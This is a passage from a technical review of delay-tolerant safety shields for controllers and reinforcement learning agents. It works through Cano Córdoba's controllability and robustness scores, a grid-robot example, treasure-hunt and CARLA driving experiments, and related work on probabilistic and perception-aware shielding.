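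The controllability score is useful only if the cutoff is longer than the delay the shield is designed for. Every state the play can reach under the shield has a controllability value of at least δ, because the shield always has an allowed action, including when it observes that state δ rounds later. If the cutoff is also δ, all these states get the same score and all allowed actions tie. Cano Córdoba uses a cutoff of three rounds, so this score cannot rank replacements in a shield designed for a delay of three rounds.

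Neither score depends on what the agent is trying to do, so an agent that keeps heading for danger will need frequent corrections even if each replacement has a high score. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) uses a criterion closer to the original idea of minimum interference. It counts the output signals the shield changes and aims to keep the total over time small.

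### An example on a grid

Cano Córdoba illustrates the choice with a robot on a grid of seven columns and nine rows. The fields (4, 4) and (6, 7), written as (column, row), are unsafe. The controller and the environment take turns moving the robot. Each can move it one field up, down, left or right, or leave it where it is. A move into a wall has no effect.

Without a delay, the controller has to leave the robot at least two steps from every unsafe field, since the environment could otherwise push it into one. The controller can always do this from a safe field.

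Suppose now that the delay is one round, the shield observes the robot at (3, 4), and the latent action is up. This action takes the robot to (3, 5), after which the environment may have moved it by one field. The robot is therefore in one of five fields:

| Possible current field | Safe actions |
|---|---|
| (3, 5) | up, left, stay |
| (2, 5) | all five |
| (4, 5) | up, left, right |
| (3, 6) | all five |
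| (3, 4) | up, left, down |

Only up and left are safe in all five. If the agent proposes right, down or stay, a post-shield has to replace it with up or left.

The thesis gives an average controllability of 74/26 for left and 73/26 for up, so left is chosen. These figures do not match the definitions, because five possible current fields and five environment replies to each action make 25 combinations, not 26.

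The averages should also be equal, because from every field that can follow either action, the robot can stay safe by moving left forever. When the robot moves left, the environment can push it back, but cannot also change its row in that round. Of these fields, only (5, 6) is to the right of column 4. From there, the robot can enter column 4 only in rows 5 to 7. It then stays on the same field or moves further left, so it never reaches (4, 4). This plan needs no observations, so it works under every delay. All these fields therefore have unlimited controllability, and left and up tie at any cutoff.

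Robustness does separate the two actions. The thesis measures it on the grid as the number of steps to the nearest unsafe field. For each possible current field, the next table gives the sum of these distances over the environment's five replies:

| Current field | Sum after left | Sum after up |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 15 | 14 |
| (2, 5) | 19 | 19 |
| (4, 5) | 10 | 10 |
| (3, 6) | 19 | 16 |
| (3, 4) | 12 | 10 |
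| Total | 75 | 69 |

The average distance is 75/25 = 3 after left and 69/25 = 2.76 after up, so the shield should choose left. Left is still the better choice if we measure robustness in rounds. The robot can move up to two fields per round, one for each player, so its robustness is half the distance, rounded up. The averages are then 1.8 for left and 1.64 for up.

The thesis instead concludes that the robustness score favours up, but it compares up with right, which the shield does not allow here, and never with left.

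### Why one score cannot replace the other

Cano Córdoba proves that neither score can be used to estimate the other in general, even with full memory, because either can be high while the other is low. Still, the two scores often lead to similar choices.

The first theorem shows that a state can be far from danger but unable to tolerate much delay. For every delay δ of at least one round and every k ≥ 0, some game has a state with controllability less than δ and robustness at least δ + k + 1.

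In the construction for k = 0, the environment moves the play from a state s onto one of two parallel tracks. The controller must choose between two actions δ rounds after s, and each action is fatal on a different track. Under a delay of δ, the latest state it has observed is still s, which does not determine the safe action. Under a delay of δ − 1, it observes the track in time to choose safely. The controllability of s is therefore δ − 1, while leaving the winning region takes δ + 1 rounds.

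To increase robustness further, Cano Córdoba adds a group of states before each exit from the winning region. The environment can move the play freely among these states, each of which has a different fatal action. A controller that sees the state late cannot choose a safe action, but the play needs an extra round to leave the winning region. Repeating this step makes the robustness as large as desired.

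A simpler proof of the same result adds k waiting rounds before s, in which the actions have no effect and the environment has no choice. The first waiting state has a robustness of δ + k + 1, but its controllability is still δ − 1, because the controller faces the same hidden choice later.

The second theorem covers the opposite case, stating that for every δ and k of at least 1, some game has a state whose robustness is at most δ and whose controllability is at least δ + k. Cano Córdoba uses a game in which the environment never has a choice. A controller with full memory can then work out the current state from its own actions, so a delay does not harm it, but a wrong action may still take it out of the winning region within a few rounds. Clear in the original street is another example.

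The difference arises because, under robustness, the controller's own mistakes count the same as dangerous moves by the environment, while controllability depends on whether the controller will learn enough in time to choose correctly.

A designer can guarantee a minimum for either value by changing the game before solving it. Designing the shield for a longer delay keeps the play in states with at least that controllability. Adding a buffer zone around the unsafe states keeps the play at a minimum distance from them. Both methods make the shield block more actions, whereas the scores are only used to choose among the actions that remain.

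### What the scores cost

A single backward search from outside the winning region computes the robustness of every state in time linear in the size of the graph.

Computing controllability requires solving the game for every delay up to the cutoff, which can take exponential time. The shield already requires the solutions for delays up to its own delay δ, so only the delays above δ add computation. In the earlier example with 1,000 states and five actions, raising the cutoff from two rounds to three adds a table with up to 125,000 entries.

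Both scores also require the averages. Cano Córdoba gives the cost of this step as

O(|S| · (|A_env| · |A|)^δ),

plus the cost of computing the scores. Here, |A_env| is again the largest number of moves that the environment has in any state. The bound comes from following every sequence of environment moves separately for every entry in the table.

This is more work than necessary, because the sums can be built up one action at a time. Let T(s; a₁ … a_k) be the sum of the scores over all paths that start in s and follow the actions a₁ to a_k. Then

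T(s; a₁ … a_k) = Σ T(s′; a₂ … a_k),

where s′ runs over the states to which the environment can take the play after a₁. With no actions left, T(s) is the score of s. The same formula counts the paths if every state has a score of 1, and dividing the first sum by the second gives the average. The cost still grows exponentially with the delay because of the possible action lists, but the number of environment moves now contributes only a single factor to each step.

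### When the environment is not random

The average treats all environment paths of the same length as equally likely, although the safety game has no probabilities. Cano Córdoba acknowledges this assumption and leaves more realistic models of the environment to future work.

Treating all paths as equally likely differs slightly from treating all moves as equally likely. Suppose the environment first chooses between x and y, and then has one move from x but four from y. Four of the five paths go through y, so y gets 80 per cent of the weight, but an environment that picked each move uniformly at random would go there only half the time. The earlier paper by Cano Córdoba and colleagues uses a third weighting, in which each possible state counts once, however many paths lead to it. Using this third weighting makes little difference in the grid example. The average distance becomes 35/12, or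 about 2.9, for left and 36/13, or about 2.8, for up, so left is still better.

Other environments can reverse the ranking. Suppose the wind always pushes the robot to the right. After the latent action and the first gust, the robot is at (4, 5). If the shield chooses left, the wind pushes the robot back to (4, 5), one step from an unsafe field. If it chooses up, the robot ends at (5, 6), two steps from the nearest unsafe field. If a designer knew about the wind and gave the paths their actual probabilities, the distance score would favour up.

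A wrong assumption about the environment can therefore lead to a poor replacement action and more interference later, but the shield remains safe because it chooses only among actions that are safe against every environment move. In the wind example, both left and up keep the robot safe, even if the wind changes direction.

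## How delay-tolerant shields performed and what they assume

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their full-memory shields in two settings, a treasure hunt on a grid and a driving simulator.

### A treasure hunt on a grid

The first test extends Chen and colleagues' escape game. A robot collects treasures while a kid chases it, and the shield must keep the two from meeting. The robot has 25 actions, from standing still to L-shaped moves of three steps, and the kid takes one step per round. Walls form dead ends that can trap the robot.

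The grid has nine rows, and its width depends on n, the number of pairs of dead ends. Cano Córdoba and colleagues give the width as 3n + 4, but the formal definition in Cano Córdoba's thesis gives 2n + 5. The robot's test runs used four dead ends (n = 2). By the formal definition, the grid is then 9 × 9 with 64 free cells, so there are 4,096 pairs of positions.

Each treasure is worth one point, and when the robot collects one, another appears at a random place. The kid's pursuit is also partly random. The table gives averages over 100 plays of 2,000 steps each. The pre-shield figures appear only in the thesis.

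| Measure | Shield | No delay | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Pre-shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Score | Post-shield, robustness | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Score | Post-shield, controllability | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| Interventions | Pre-shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |
| Interventions | Post-shield, robustness | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
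| Interventions | Post-shield, controllability | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |

A delay of three rounds lowers the robot's score by 33 to 40 per cent, because the shield has to keep the robot further from where it last saw the kid. The shields also intervene more often, but even at the longest delay the post-shields replace only about 6 per cent of the robot's actions.

The pre-shield gives the highest score at every delay, probably because the robot chooses among the safe actions itself and can keep heading for the treasure. It also intervenes most often, but the totals are hard to compare because withholding an action counts as an intervention even if the robot would have chosen another one.

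The two scores for choosing replacements perform about equally well. With delays of up to two rounds, the controllability score leads to 6 to 11 per cent fewer interventions than the robustness score. With a delay of three rounds, the difference disappears, even though only the robustness score can still rank the actions. The experiments do not include a comparison with random safe replacements at every delay, so they do not show whether either score reduces interference.

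Cano Córdoba and colleagues found that the time needed to compute robustness shields grows exponentially with the delay, as is usual. Controllability shields take about the same time at every delay because the program always solves the game up to the cutoff.

### Driving in a simulator

The second test uses CARLA, an urban driving simulator. Cano Córdoba and colleagues made its standard driver more reckless and had a shield correct it. One round of the game corresponds to half a second in the simulator.

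In the first scenario, two cars approach an intersection without traffic lights, and the shield controls one of them. The model describes each car by two variables:

- its distance to the crossing, from 0 to 100 metres in steps of 2 metres;
- its speed, from 0 to 20 m/s in steps of 1 m/s.

This gives about 1.15 million combinations for the two cars. Each car can accelerate, brake or coast. Accelerating or braking at 2 m/s² changes its speed by 1 m/s per round. A car with speed v and acceleration a gets v/2 + a/8 metres closer to the crossing in one round. A state is unsafe if both cars are at the same distance from the crossing.

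Without a delay, the shield brakes continuously until the danger is over. With longer delays, it starts braking earlier and stays active for longer in total, but switches on and off several times. This is because it brakes for the worst the other car could have done, and the delayed observation often shows a moment later that the other car did something harmless. The shields prevented a collision in every situation tested, with various starting positions and speeds.

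In the second scenario, the car approaches a crosswalk, and the pedestrian described earlier can walk one metre per round. A state is unsafe if the car is moving faster than 2 m/s, is less than 5 metres from the pedestrian, and is farther from the crosswalk than the pedestrian is. When the delay is longer, the shield brakes farther from the pedestrian.

The table gives the time needed to compute each shield, in seconds.

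| Scenario | No delay | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 1.5 | 13 | 48 | 167 |
| Pedestrian | 0.8 | 9 | 34 | 119 |

After the first round of delay, each further round multiplies the time needed to compute the shield by 3.5 to 3.8, close to the factor of three expected from the car's three actions. The shield is computed before the drive. On the road it only looks up entries in a table, which takes negligible time, according to Cano Córdoba and colleagues.

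The thesis describes two replacement rules for the intersection. One maximises robustness, and the other always picks the most cautious safe action, preferring braking to coasting and coasting to accelerating. It is unclear which rule produced the results.

### What the word "guarantee" covers

In the driving experiments, the game occasionally entered states where the shield allowed no action, but the car never violated the safety specification. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute these cases to discretisation errors, which arise because the model rounds continuous positions and speeds to a grid.

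Pruning rules out such states in the model, so something must have moved in a way the model does not allow, even though the model deliberately overestimates acceleration and underestimates braking power.

The coarse grid makes such errors likely. A car that coasts at 1 m/s covers half a metre per round, but the grid has steps of 2 metres. In the model, the car never moves if distances are rounded to the nearest step, and moves four times too fast if they are rounded up. To be sure of covering the real motion, the model would have to allow the car both to stay put and to move one step.

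The specification is therefore guaranteed to hold only as long as everything moves as the model allows. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the shield's behaviour is undefined once play leaves the model. It is encouraging that no violation followed in the experiments, but the proof does not explain this result because the theorem no longer applies.

The guarantee also covers only what the specification forbids. At the intersection, the specification forbids the harmless case where two cars are both 60 metres from the crossing, but allows one car to be at the crossing while the other is 2 metres away, where real cars might touch. At the crosswalk, it allows a car to roll into a pedestrian at 2 m/s (about 7 km/h).

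Cano Córdoba expects a finer model to make the discretisation errors negligible, but the incremental algorithm could then take much longer. If each round lasted a quarter of a second, a delay of 1.5 seconds would be six rounds instead of three. If the computing time kept growing by a factor of 3.5 with each extra round of delay, the intersection shield would take about two hours instead of under three minutes, even without a finer grid.

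Pruning can reduce computation time, but only if much of the model is unsafe. Cano and colleagues compute shields for speed, acceleration and jerk limits by solving the game for one limit at a time and discarding losing histories before adding the next. For one vehicle on a 540 × 120 grid, this removed almost 90 per cent of the candidates at each later stage, and the computation took 24 seconds. Solving for all the limits at once did not finish within the 60 seconds allowed. With a faster vehicle and looser limits on the same grid, the early stages removed nothing, and both methods ran out of time.

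### If the real delay is longer

If the shield's newest information is older than the assumed maximum, the shield may allow fatal actions. Suppose a shield for the street game is built for no delay, but its observations arrive one round late. It receives the observation Clear and lets the car drive slowly. A pedestrian may have reached the kerb in the meantime, which puts the game in Ready, where driving slowly can end in a collision.

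Control engineers have studied this problem for systems with continuous motion. They often use a barrier function, which assigns each state a number that is non-negative exactly when the state is safe. A safety filter then changes the controller's command only as much as needed to keep the number from falling below zero. The closer the number is to zero, the more slowly the filter lets it fall.

*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) extends one version of this method to commands that take effect late. Its filter uses the present state and the commands already sent to predict the state in which the next command will take effect, then checks the safety condition there. The earlier commands play the same role as the latent actions in a delayed game.

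They simulate a car that travels at 20 m/s and wants to reach 24 m/s, while the car 105 metres ahead drives at a constant 14 m/s. The car must keep a safe distance without exceeding an acceleration or braking limit of 1.96 m/s². Its commands take effect after 1.2 seconds:

- A filter that ignores the delay brakes too late and violates both limits.
- A filter that predicts the state correctly keeps to both. The car's motion is as safe as without a delay.
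- A filter that assumes a delay of only 0.6 seconds violates the distance limit.
- With an added safety margin, the filter keeps to both limits despite the same wrong assumption.

The proof for the last filter requires a bound on the effect of the prediction error. If the effect is larger than the margin allows for, the proof guarantees only that the car stays within some distance of the safe set. Commands already sent at the start must also be safe, since the filter cannot change them. A delayed safety game has the same requirement for its opening actions.

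The prediction can be exact here because the car in front never changes its speed. This filter therefore has to account for only one possible current state, while a shield usually has to account for many.

*Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation* (2024) estimates the delay while the system runs, comparing predicted states with the real ones and adjusting the estimate to reduce the difference. If the initial error is within a known bound and the signals stay bounded, the error in the estimate never grows, so the filter can become less cautious over time. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) addresses delays that are missing from the model, for linear systems that run in discrete steps.

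### Replacing the worst case with probabilities

A worst-case model has to set a limit on what the environment can do. The crosswalk model limits pedestrians to one metre per half-second, or 2 m/s. In another chapter of the thesis, Cano Córdoba models pedestrians in a car park as moving at random. Their velocity in each of two directions follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 m/s for adults and 3 m/s for children. Under that model, an adult would exceed the crosswalk model's limit about 61 per cent of the time and a child about 80 per cent. No higher limit would cover every possible speed, because a normal distribution has no maximum.

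Probabilistic shields avoid this difficulty by allowing some risk. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. For each action, the shield computes the chance of avoiding harm over a chosen number of steps if the agent takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. It blocks the action if this chance is less than λ times that of the safest action. For example, if λ = 0.6 and the safest action has a 75 per cent chance of avoiding harm, the shield blocks every action with a chance below 45 per cent.

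Cano Córdoba tested such a shield on a simulated self-parking car, running 20 arrangements of pedestrians for 20 seconds each. An automatic emergency brake was active 19 per cent of the time on its own and 8 per cent with the shield added. The shield on its own gave the smoothest ride, with an average jerk of 0.65 m/s³ compared with 1.00 for the brake alone, though the results varied widely between runs. The results table does not count collisions, so it measures comfort and efficiency better than safety.

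The car used a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian and took only actions that all of them allowed. No action would be left if one shield allowed only braking while another allowed only acceleration, which could happen but never did in the tests.

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. Cano Córdoba proves this with a small example, to which we add numbers here. Action a has a 95 per cent chance of returning the agent to the starting state and otherwise causes a crash. Action b ends the game, with a 1 per cent chance of a crash. After taking a once, the agent can still switch to b, so its best chance of avoiding a crash is about 94 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if it takes b immediately. A shield with λ = 0.9 therefore allows a every time. An agent that always takes a will probably crash within 14 rounds, and will almost surely crash eventually.

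*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) solves this problem by adding safety information to the state so that the shield can limit the total risk during training and use. The method requires known probabilities for everything relevant to safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a set of possible probabilities and guards against the worst of them. If the set comes from sampled data, the shield is safe with high confidence, and more data let the agent perform better.

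A shield with a non-zero risk limit still allows some accidents. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learns to cross slippery ground beside lava. Shields with risk limits of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent both left a few violations during training, while an agent without a shield kept having accidents throughout.

These methods alone do not solve the problem of late observations. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave shields that handle both delays and probabilities to future work.

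### Observations that are wrong as well as late

Delayed safety games model observations as late but always correct. But a camera system may mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post. The shield then starts from the wrong state, and the states it accounts for may not include the real current one.

One solution, as in the subset construction, is to allow only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations so far. Carr and colleagues build shields of this kind for partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent receives only indirect signals about the state. Building them requires knowing which signals are possible in each state, but not how likely they are. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that safety can still fail if the model omits a transition or signal that occurs in reality.

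Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, find that this approach can be too cautious to be useful. If a vision system could confuse almost any two states, however rarely, there may be no action that is safe in all of them. Their own shield takes the probabilities into account in three steps:

1. It uses labelled test data to estimate how often the vision system gives each answer in each state. Since the data are limited, each estimate is an interval.
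2. While the agent runs, the shield keeps track of all the probability distributions over states that are consistent with these intervals and with what it has observed.
3. It starts from an ordinary shield that would work with perfect vision. It allows an action only if, under every one of these distributions, the ordinary shield would allow it with at least a chosen probability.

Suppose the car in the street game assigns equal probability to Clear and Ready before the camera reports. The camera always reports Clear when the state is Clear, but also reports Clear between 1 and 5 per cent of the time when the state is Ready. If it reports Clear, the probability of Ready is at most 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8 per cent. Driving slowly is safe in Clear, so the shield allows it if the required probability of safety is 95 per cent, but not if it is 99 per cent.

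The guarantee holds for a limited number of steps and only if the true error rates lie within the intervals. Scarbro and Mangal report better safety than with existing methods in four case studies, including one of an aircraft that taxies by camera. The version of their method with a proof is too slow for the largest models, and a faster version based on sampling lacks the proof.

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the vision system instead returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability. Scarbro and Mangal explain that this guarantee can fail when the agent visits different states from those in the test data. A shield can change which states the agent visits by altering its behaviour.

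### Does the register have to be so long?

The last assumption is that the shield's register stores every latent action correctly. If the register is too short to hold them all, a suitable shield may be hard to find or may not exist. A wrong entry is also dangerous. If a command gets lost in the triangle game, a shield with a delay of one round may observe c1 and have a stored in its register although the system carried out b. It then allows a in c3, where a is unsafe.

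Reinforcement learning under delay usually gives the agent the same information, so the number of situations it has to learn about grows as fast as the size of the queue game. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) reduces this number by merging situations that imply the same probabilities for the current state. If actions have no random effects, at most |S| situations remain. In the earlier example with 1,000 states, five actions and a delay of six rounds, that would be at most 1,000 situations instead of 15.6 million. With random effects, merging is generally only approximate, but Lee and colleagues bound the resulting loss in performance.

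Other methods let the agent estimate the current state before it can observe it. In *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025), a neural network predicts the current state from the last observation and the stored actions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) keeps a probability distribution over the current state when delays vary. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) uses each observation only after all earlier ones have arrived and been used.

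Such agents can perform well on average, but good predictions don't guarantee safety. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) therefore recommends combining a delay-aware agent with a separate safety filter.

Merging situations could also make the shields in both of Cano Córdoba and colleagues' experiments much smaller. In their models, the robot or car moves exactly as its actions dictate, and the kid, pedestrian or other car moves independently of it. The latent actions matter only because they determine the current state of the robot or car. The shield can therefore discard them and keep only that state and the last observed state of the kid, pedestrian or other car.

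This gives an ordinary safety game on such pairs. A pair is unsafe if the other side could by now have reached a place where the two collide. In each round, the controller chooses an action, and the next observation reveals one more of the other side's moves. The controller has the same relevant information as in the delayed game, so it wins one game exactly when it wins the other.

For a delay of three rounds, the table for the treasure hunt would have at most 4,096 entries instead of up to 64 million, and the table for the intersection would have about 1.15 million instead of up to 31 million. A longer delay would not enlarge either table, so it would be much more practical to use shorter rounds, which allow a more accurate model of the car.
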